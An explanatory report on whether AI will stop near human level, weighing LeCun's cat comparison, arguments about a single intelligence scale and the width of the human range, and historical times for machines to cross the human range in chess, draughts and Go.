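# Will AI stop near human level? The range from a cat to a clever human, and the proposed limits on machine ability

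## The claim that AI will stay between a cat and a clever human

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people and animals do by thinking, such as recognising objects, using language, planning and proving theorems. A common view places AI between a cat and a clever human, more capable than an animal but no more capable than a gifted person for as far ahead as anyone needs to plan. Machines that could do the work of a competent chemist would disrupt the labour market. But laws and careers planned around such machines might be of little use if a machine surpassed the best chemist by as much as the chemist surpasses a cat.

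People who make the claim may mean that AI is in this range now, that it will pass through the range slowly, over decades, or that it will level off within the range, at about the ability of the most capable humans. The third idea is called the human ceiling in this report.

These readings need different evidence. To find out where AI is now, researchers can give today's systems and living creatures the same tasks and compare the results. To find out whether AI passes through the range slowly, they can measure the crossing time for a task, which is the number of years between a machine first matching an untrained adult and a machine first beating the best human. The human ceiling is harder to support, because at any one time a system on its way past human ability looks the same as one that has stopped there. Its defenders need either a curve that flattens near the best human while money,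 data and computing power keep growing, or a mechanism that explains why the curve will flatten there. Any task on which machines have gone well past the best human is evidence against a general ceiling, though other tasks could still have ceilings.

Someone can hold one of these views and reject the others. For example, they can think that AI is still dumber than a cat but will one day far surpass humans. Whether AI moves slowly through the range from cat to clever human or stops there permanently may make little difference to a government planning the next ten years, but it matters to anyone thinking about the century.

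The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A language model takes some text and scores every word in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the model makes predictions about example data, and an algorithm makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to favour whatever scored well. Researchers compare the finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them.

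### Why a cat

The comparison with a cat comes largely from Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024. His February 2024 version, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, starts with the size of a house cat's brain, which he put at about 800 million neurons. With 2,000 synapses, or connections, for each neuron, that makes 1.6 trillion synapses. LeCun treated a synapse as the counterpart of a parameter. According to figures circulating at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 ran on eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or about 1.76 trillion in all. The largest language models had therefore perhaps reached the size of a cat's brain, and LeCun asked why they were not as smart as a cat, which can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason a little. The neuron count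 is LeCun's own, and nobody has shown that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, so the calculation is more useful for posing his question than as a measurement.

The comparison with a cat is still useful, because fluent language makes a machine seem generally intelligent. In people, the two usually go together. A cat has no language, but it can judge a jump, remember where the food is and stalk a bird.

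LeCun kept using the comparison that year. When a researcher leaving OpenAI called in May for urgent work on controlling machines smarter than people, he replied that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat (the post is in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). In October he told the Wall Street Journal that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, long-term memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and that the leading AI systems had none of these. According to Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?* (2024), he argued that more chips and more data would not produce superintelligent AI, though he did not say it was impossible.

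Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also compared AI to a cat in 2024, in a public conversation with the former British prime minister Tony Blair. "We're still not even at cat intelligence yet, as a general system," he said. Tom's Hardware reported the remark under the headline *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat*, although Hassabis had placed AI below that level. He added that AI was already better than the best people in the world in certain areas, such as playing games. He thought it still lacked planning, memory, the use of tools and the ability to ask good questions, and he expected that adding them would take both big breakthroughs and more computing power.

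That remark depends heavily on the words "as a general system". A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article fairly complained that cats can't tell him much about the history of mathematics and that ChatGPT can't catch a mouse. A machine may be superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at others that look similar, a pattern now commonly called jagged intelligence, as in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Animals' abilities are uneven too. In a passage that appears in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that many machines and many animals already outdo people in narrow domains. Ranking a language model below a cat requires deciding that catching a mouse counts for more than explaining the history of mathematics, and people dispute whether any single scale can settle such comparisons.

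### What LeCun and Hassabis think now

LeCun has largely kept his view since leaving Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. According to Smith (2025), the company aims to build systems that understand physics and maintain persistent memory, two of the abilities LeCun had credited to cats. It plans to do this with a "world model", which LeCun defined in an April 2026 lecture as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that will follow. A machine with such a model can plan by predicting the results of different actions before choosing one. LeCun's design learns an abstract summary of a scene and makes its predictions about that summary. It does not try to predict every pixel of a video, because most of the detail is unpredictable and the result is a blur.

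At best, LeCun said in the same lecture, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he also dismissed as "complete BS" the industry's bet that language models will reach human intelligence. In July he was still saying, The Next Web reported from Paris, that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can do. His evidence was the absence of domestic robots and of Level 5 self-driving cars. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, so the point about cars depends on "Level 5", which means a car that can drive anywhere a person could. This is a reasonable case that machines are worse than a cat at getting around an unfamiliar house, but it has little bearing on how they compare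 with people at law or algebra.

A more recent version of LeCun's argument is about data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese technology report of 30 November, gives his calculation from an interview clip. A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), at about three bytes each, which he rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, receiving about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never give human-level AI. Even if he is right, this applies only to models trained on text alone, and Google, for one, built its Gemini models to handle images and video from the beginning. LeCun replies that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text still misses most of how the physical world works. But his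 argument is about methods he thinks fall short of human ability, and he is raising over a billion dollars to build an alternative, so it doesn't support a human-level limit on AI in general.

Hassabis's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) shortened considerably during 2026. In January he put it five to ten years away. By April he thought it very likely within five years, by June he was saying three to five, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) traces these forecasts from April onwards. Press accounts of his earlier figures don't all agree, but the direction is clear enough. In the January interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he listed the missing abilities as continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of what a model holds in view at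 one time, and longer-term reasoning and planning. Memory and planning were also on his 2024 list, as was tool use, which he no longer named. He also rejected LeCun's view that large language models are a dead end. For him, the open question is whether they are a key component of AGI or the only one.

Hassabis's forecast of AGI describes a machine further beyond a clever human than it may sound, because his standard for AGI is unusually demanding. The machine must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including inventing a new theory of physics or a new genre of art, and he would add the physical skill of elite athletes. He has proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system receives only the science known before a certain date and has to make Einstein's later discoveries itself. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three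 Years*, gives a cut-off of 1911 and general relativity as the target, while 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives 1901 and the papers of 1905. When Kantrowitz suggested that a machine with all these abilities would count as superintelligent, Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have managed each of them. But no individual has managed all of them, so a single system with Einstein's physics and Mozart's music would already exceed every person who has lived, at least in breadth.

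### Human level and beyond

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), a companion page to a book on the dangers of AI, mostly avoids the phrase "human-level intelligence" because of this kind of confusion. The phrase is usable when tied to a particular task. The human range on a task runs from the performance of an untrained adult to that of the best human. A system is at human level when it performs within that range, and superhuman when it does better than the best human. The range can be wide. According to the same page, no one can name the day when computers began to play human-level chess, though that day had certainly passed by the time they could crush the world champion.

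A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that neither individuals nor groups of people could compete with such a system in any domain of practical importance. A chess program is superhuman at chess but far from superintelligent.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is a convenient marker for the top of the range, since a limit at human level would stop machines at the ability of Good's clever man. Good also noticed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people can design, including itself.

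### Two drawings of the scale

Asked to place animals and people on a line of increasing intelligence, with a mouse near the low end, many people would put a dull person not far past a chimpanzee and Albert Einstein much further along. An alternative drawing puts the dull person and Einstein very close together, far from the mouse, and continues the line past them both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew the rival version and discussed it on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. He had shown it to Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, who objected that "Einstein should be way off on the right." The blog's readers were also divided. One suggested that the two pictures may represent different things. If the line stands for the effort of designing a mind, humans belong close together, because evolution took far longer to get from the chimpanzees'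 ancestors to people than to produce the differences among people. It is less obvious that they belong close together if the line stands for what a mind can accomplish, such as inventing new technology. That also depends on whether equal steps along the line mean equal amounts or equal multiples.

The two pictures lead to different expectations of AI. If the gap between a dull person and Einstein is wide, a machine that has just matched the dull person still has most of the way to go, and slow progress seems natural. If the gap is narrow, a machine that took decades to get from mouse to dull person might pass Einstein very soon afterwards. Finding out which picture is more accurate requires measurement on each task. But neither picture shows a limit that would prevent a machine from eventually reaching Einstein's level and continuing past it.

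If AI does stop near human level, some obstacle must stop it, and people have proposed several: the physics of chips and the supply of electricity, AI's dependence on human data, the difficulty of some computations, the unpredictability of the world, and diminishing returns to research. For each one, we need to know both whether the obstacle is real and whether it would limit AI near human level or somewhere else. The speed of light is a real limit on transport, for example, but it didn't stop cars from becoming faster than horses. An obstacle might also limit AI below human level on some tasks and far above it on others, which would make AI's abilities uneven without setting a common ceiling. To keep AI between a cat and a clever human, an obstacle would have to stop it close to the best human performance on most of the tasks that matter. That would require either a considerable coincidence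 or some connection between the obstacle and humans in particular, which the dependence on human data might provide.

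## Whether a single scale of intelligence makes sense

Saying that AI lies between a cat and a clever human assumes that all three can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubted that such a scale exists in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). If it did, he argued, scientists could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a cat by intelligence, and they have no evidence for any such ranking. He wrote that a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, though it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks of intelligence as many abilities, each with its own scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If he is right, people can judge where AI lies between a cat and a clever human only for a specific task.

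### Human level as a standard

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel set out this objection more carefully in February 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They criticize the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all intelligent beings on one scale and has AI climbing from narrow skills through human level to superintelligence. They argue that human level is a poor landmark on this scale. It shifts as people change their minds about what counts. Chess, for example, was considered a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. Using human level as the standard is also arguably unprincipled, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody uses them as the standard. Finally, human level is vague, and most of their case depends on this.

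To score a system's general intelligence, someone could list the kinds of task a mind might face, decide how much each one matters, measure the system's performance on each, and combine the results. They might add a rule that severe incompetence at an important task lowers the whole score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be another method that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

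Their own definition of intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. By this definition, people are less general than they tend to think, since almost all human plans fail in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. A language model also fails if its server is in a desert with no electricity, and a self-driving car can't enter a chess tournament. There are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to list and weigh them, so a single score depends on the interests of whoever drew up the list. IQ tests don't solve this problem. Language models can beat the human average on them, but even if the puzzles predict wider abilities in people, that correlation may not hold for a machine built quite differently.

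Chilson and Schwitzgebel would replace the ladder with a comparison they call familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, outwardly in what it does or inwardly in how it does it. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest we have met. It can be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in the next, and can make bizarre errors in a domain where it is otherwise superb. Researchers can alter a photograph in ways no person would notice and make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard this as a blind spot, like a human optical illusion, and deny that one such failure shows a general lack of intelligence. (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and would rather talk about power, the ability to change one's environment, than about intelligence.)

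The complaint about shifting standards is fairly easy to answer by naming a task and measuring the human range on it. The complaint about weights is much harder to answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as humans and machines have different architectures, but I think this needs a further argument.

Machines are built differently from people, which is a good reason to expect their abilities to be uneven, with strengths and weaknesses in odd places. But we can't infer from this how weak they will be at what they do worst. A machine could have an equally strange mix of abilities and still be better than the best humans at everything.

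### Humans as specialists

LeCun says that it makes sense to talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence, but that general intelligence does not exist (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2020, *Human ≠ AGI*). On this view, the human end of the line from cat to human is not intelligence in general. His example is the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If a surgeon cut an infant's nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order, all the information would still reach the brain. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex is built for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the scene. A program that wasn't built this way could learn equally well from either arrangement.

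Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that humans are not general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Programs can estimate what a speaker's face looks like from a recording of the voice, and can predict age and smoking status from images of the retina. He thinks no unaided human could learn to do these things. A truly human-level machine would also fail at tasks that most people can't do, such as multiplying 317 by 913 in their heads.

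LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that human intelligence is specialised, but they rank machines very differently. LeCun put the AI of 2024 below a cat. Yampolskiy suggested in 2020 that AI might already be smarter than any individual person if one averaged over all possible problems. They disagree largely because they count different tasks. LeCun's comparison is easier to defend if "cat-level" means able to do everything a cat can do, since testing that doesn't require an overall score.

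### Whether abilities rise together

A single scale would be less arbitrary if abilities tended to rise and fall together, because most reasonable weightings would then give similar rankings. Human abilities do, to a considerable extent. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of it, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

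Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

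These figures partly reflect when the models were released. Later models generally do better than earlier ones on every benchmark, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a sample that spans several years. When Krakauer compared only models from the same period, the first component's share was 92 per cent for March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 per cent from September 2024, after models specialised for reasoning arrived. The later group had only four models, so the fall is only suggestive.

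In the largest of these studies, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 publicly available models on six benchmarks. They found a strong general factor that rises reliably with model size, but they call the assumption of a single dimension "untenable" because the benchmarks also measure separate abilities that the general factor leaves out. Only one of the models in the top 1 per cent of the public leaderboard stayed there when they ranked the models by the general factor alone. Training associated with better instruction-following also tended to go with worse results on a benchmark of looser, story-based reasoning. This modestly supports Kelly's argument that a mind, like any other piece of engineering, has to trade one ability against another.

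*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two possible reasons why the scores move together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improving one need not improve the others, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. In Epoch AI's data, the main component accounted for about half the variation. A weaker second component distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at long computer tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

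None of these studies puts people and machines on the same scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to do so in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so a single number can't rank people and models correctly on both. The lab had to leave the benchmarks that people find easy out of its single-scale version. A version with four axes predicted held-out scores much better. At the end of August 2026, the four-axis version placed the leading models above every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. It placed them about level with a skilled generalist on long computer tasks, and between the average person and experts on abstract puzzles, though the gap with experts has probably narrowed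 since. These positions are uncertain, because the lab had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. That uncertainty doesn't affect the conflict between the puzzles and the science questions, which appears in the raw scores.

A single scale is a fair summary of how language models compare with one another, but a bad one of how they compare with people, and no cат has been given any of these tests. Even among models, the scale is better for ranking them than for measuring the gaps between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not really the same gain as going from 115 to 130.

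### Robots compared with animals

Cats are good at tasks that need a body, so the fairest machines to compare them with are robots. Cats fail at hunting more often than their reputation suggests. *Feral Cats Are Better Killers in Open Habitats, Revealed by Animal-Borne Video* reports that feral cats wearing cameras succeeded in 32 of 101 recorded hunts. In *Predation and Risk Behaviors of Free-Roaming Owned Cats in Auckland, New Zealand*, pet cats caught something in 40 of 121 attempts, and most of the identifiable prey were invertebrates.

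A robot can have a higher success rate than this and still be much worse at the job. In *Spatiotemporal Agility*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) strapped a small basket to a four-legged robot and threw tennis balls that would land within two metres of it about a second after the throw. The ball hit the basket or its rim in 62 to 64 per cent of throws. But a tennis ball follows a predictable arc and doesn't dodge, and the robot relied on two fixed cameras elsewhere in the room. The researchers call their rate of clean catches "modest" and note that dogs seem to intercept thrown objects easily.

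Some machines can do fast physical tasks, though. Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, has a high-speed arm and a network of cameras around the table. Nature Asia's *Table tennis robot aces it* (2026) reports that in its April 2025 matches Ace beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 it won matches against seven ranked professionals, one of them 26th in the world among women. Miu Hirano, an Olympic medallist who lost to Ace, thought it could rank in the women's top ten but only about 50th among men. This puts Ace near the top of the human range at table tennis, but it plays no other sport.

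Robots can now cross a cluttered room, with some odd weaknesses. A humanoid in *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) walked 38 metres through a crowded laboratory and hit nothing in any of the real-world trials. But its laser sensor can't reliably detect glass, so in one trial the researchers covered a glass door and window with cardboard in case it walked into them. Another robot, in *TravExplorer* (2026), squeezed through gaps as narrow as 50 centimetres. The robot in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) always got past a mannequin lying on the floor, but in one set of trials it brushed the mannequin 30 per cent of the time, mostly by misjudging thin parts such as the legs. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026), one control program succeeded in 71 per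 cent of attempts in a small layout but 48 per cent in a larger version.

*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that legged robots are reliable on flat ground and increasingly good on rough ground, but lack an understanding of what is around them and the dexterity to place their feet carefully. A cat walking along a shelf of ornaments has at least the dexterity. But robots are improving quickly. The designer of a set of household tests for humanoids told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible". He had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require a sense of touch, but robots managed them with cameras alone.

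Most of these robots run specialised control software. Language models react slowly, so when Anthropic tested how well they could control a robot directly, it paused the simulation while the model worked out each move. A cat hunting a mouse has to react in real time.

### Five tasks and two rankings

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. It scores a cat, an untrained adult and a leading AI model of 2026 from 0 to 10 on five tasks. The scores are rough judgements. The model can run code and send commands to a legged robot, while the adult has to catch prey with bare hands and do arithmetic without a calculator. Most adults can prove very little, but the best models can prove research-level theorems. For projects that last weeks, one guide is MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI works alone for weeks to rebuild real computer programs. The best model had scored 56 per cent by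 July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Most adults couldn't write those programs, but they do organise house moves and weddings. The cat gets nothing for projects, although raising a litter might deserve a point or two.

| Task | Cat | Adult | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching moving prey | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Crossing a cluttered room | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 5 | 10 |
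| Proving theorems | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Running a project for weeks | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| **Total if the two physical tasks count four times** | 76 | 62 | 56 |
| **Total if the other three tasks count four times** | 19 | 68 | 104 |

With the first set of weights, the cat ranks first and the model last. The second set reverses the order. The first would suit someone choosing an animal or machine to keep mice out of a barn, and the second would suit someone hiring for an office. Changing individual scores doesn't stop the ranking from depending on the weights. If the model deserved 5 for catching prey, it would overtake the adult in the first ranking but still lose to the cat. The ranking also depends on which tools are allowed, since an adult with a few mousetraps may well beat the cat.

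Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Suppose one system scores a₁ to a₅ on the five tasks and another scores b₁ to b₅. With weights w₁ to w₅, the difference between their totals is w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w₅(a₅ − b₅). If the first system is better at every task, every bracket is positive, so its total is higher as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. A new model that beats its predecessor at every task is therefore clearly better. "Smarter than humans" would have an equally clear meaning for a machine that beat people at every task, so Kelly goes too far when he calls the phrase meaningless. He predicts that no single machine will ever do this, because of the trade-offs between abilities. But trade-offs limit what a designer can do with a given budget and a given state of knowledge, and both have grown. For example, a new phone can have a better camera, a better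 screen and a faster processor than an old one.

The table gives no such clear ranking of the adult and the model. The model is worse than the adult at three of the tasks and better at two, and it is also worse than the cat at catching prey and crossing a room. Because of this uneven ability, or jaggedness, a machine can be below the range from cat to clever human on some tasks and above it on others. An average of the five scores might fall inside the range, but it would not describe the model's performance on any of the tasks.

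The original claim can only be assessed one task at a time, by asking whether machines are below, within or above the human range and whether they are still improving. People who care about different tasks can then reach different conclusions about AI without disagreeing about any fact. They would have to agree only if machines became better than people at every task on the list, since no weighting of the tasks could then put a person ahead.

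## How wide the human range is and how long AI takes to cross it

Yudkowsky places the dull person and Einstein at almost the same point on the scale of intelligence, and his argument starts from anatomy. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, now on the site Read the Sequences, he pointed out that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had a few minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compared to tweaks to an engine. A chimpanzee's brain is far more different from either of theirs, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of the two was the genius. The gap between the two people looks enormous to us because we deal only with other people.

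If the effort of building a mind depends on its design, the last step to Einstein should be short. *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that AI might therefore make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence". People would see a jump even if the AI's progress had not sped up, because it would have passed from one end of their scale to the other.

Some readers objected that ranking minds by their accomplishments might give a quite different scale from ranking them by their designs. Yudkowsky replied that the two scales would differ less than they thought. Accomplishments also depend on luck. If one of two identical Einsteins is sent to a lunatic asylum and the other is free to do physics, only the second will look like a genius. A commenter at Overcoming Bias had a better reason for doubt. Einstein and the dull person both learned a language as children without being taught its grammar,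 and both understand objects and other people. They may differ much more in deliberate reasoning, which a skilled thinker practises for hours every day, using methods that took a culture a long time to develop.

### Broken machines and good designs

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, disputes the inference from brain anatomy to engineering. She accepts that human brains are nearly identical, but argues that the smartest people may have better copies of the same design rather than a better design.

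Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, so an afternoon's repairs may fix it. A car built from scratch contains none of that work, so its builder can't infer from the rocket cars that it will soon go fast once it can crawl. She adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and that AI passed "dead-human-level" years ago without quickly surpassing living people.

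A reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and said her point was that similar structure isn't enough. The same reader suggested that computers might also quickly become better copies of one design. Grace thought it would be strange for a well-funded field to have a good design and only broken copies of it. The reader's suggestion looks stronger now than it did in 2015, since developers have made language models much better by training larger ones for longer, with fairly modest changes to the design.

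Grace also had an explanation for why people vary so much. Children are born with new mutations, some of which do harm. Selection removes the harmful ones slowly, because a slightly harmful mutation only slightly reduces the number of children its carriers have. Suppose each child has U new harmful mutations, and each mutation cuts its carrier's expected number of surviving children by a fraction s. If people carry n of these mutations on average, selection removes about s × n per person in each generation. The average stops changing when removals equal arrivals, so

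n = U / s

As an illustration, if each child had one new mutation and each mutation reduced reproductive success by 1 per cent, people would carry 100 mutations each on average. By chance some would carry 80 and others 120, and if the mutations affected the brain, ability would vary too. The formula has no term for the difficulty of designing a better brain, so people would vary in this way however easy or hard brains were to improve.

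This reply refutes Yudkowsky's inference but doesn't prove the opposite. If harmful mutations produce variation in any case, the variation is poor evidence about AI in either direction, so we need to measure the range on actual tasks.

### How far the best people are from the rest

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects measurements of how much human performance varies. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their bodies have nearly the same design. The researchers and students were probably above average, so the full human range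 must be wider. But practice and motivation account for an unknown share of these differences.

The blogger Scott Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's evidence convincing, and in 2017 he tried to reconcile them in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He accepted that harmful mutations explain why people vary, but still thought a mouse must be much further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein.

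One of Alexander's ideas was that people play chess with brains that didn't evolve for it. He imagined a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Weak chess players may use their brains like this, while masters have learned to apply more of the brain's power directly. The range of chess ability would then be wide even if brains differed little. Alexander saw that this couldn't be the whole answer, because driving relies on abilities that brains did evolve for, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

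He also considered that an AI's abilities might be uneven. A self-driving car might have superhuman reflexes and be hopeless on ice, making it about human level on average. But he was surprised that such averages fall within the human range so often. One of his readers had a good explanation: people only hold contests when both sides have a chance, so nobody organises a spreadsheet-compiling match between a person and a computer.

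Alexander's last idea was that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong, and that people are so far above other animals that even small flaws in a human brain greatly reduce its intelligence. Perhaps a mouse scores 10 on some zoological IQ test, a chimpanzee 20, a dull person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At a steady pace, a project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would need another 45 to reach Einstein, and would spend most of that time inside the human range.

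He admitted that his evidence for this was thin. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. He thought this difference was about equal to the one between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's. He put chimpanzee brains at 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, which makes the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's at least 550, compared with 450 among the men, so his comparison slightly overstates the human range. Volume also doesn't reflect mutations that make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

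But a wide human range does not imply a ceiling at human level. Alexander pointed out that if humans evolved to be so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

### Measuring the range in chess

Chess is the easiest task on which to check these ideas, because players have Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number computed from wins and losses, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

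E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Players with equal ratings each expect to score a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11, or odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

The best chess program in 2024 had a rating of 3643, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in 2014. Under the Elo formula, this 761-point difference gives the program an expected score of about 98.8 points in 100 games against Carlsen at his best. The figure is approximate because programs get their ratings mainly by playing other programs.

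A beginner has a rating of about 800, so the human range at chess is about 2,080 points wide. By the same formula, Carlsen's odds against a beginner would be about 160,000 to one. These odds are more of an extrapolation than a prediction, but they give some idea of how much skill varies among people who know the rules.

### Crossing times

| Task | Machine reaches the bottom of the range | Machine reaches the top | Crossing time |
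|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years |
| Limit poker | 1997 (above-average player) | 2015 | 18 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing time at about 49 years. It starts at a rating of 800, which one program had supposedly reached by 1957, though the source of that rating is unclear. It ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and passed the highest human rating. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player overall. People often give the crossing time as about 40 years, a figure from an older chart that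 starts at 1300, already well above a beginner.

These figures are rough, but they show no sign that chess programs slowed down near the level of the best human. The top program gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to July 2020, when it reached 3558. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) found fairly regular progress between 1984 and 2018, with the largest jump, in 2008, worth about four years of normal progress.

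The dates for draughts are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start from Arthur Samuel's program, which he demonstrated on television in 1956, and the end from a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat him. By 2007 researchers had worked out how either side can always force a draw, so progress by that measure stopped at perfect play.

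For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which rarely played people in tournaments. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a match in May 2017, and that October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. In the Elo system, the October version's odds against Ke Jie are its odds against the May version multiplied by the May version's odds against him. The October version would therefore be at least his equal if the May version, which had won the match, could win even 11 per cent of its games against him.

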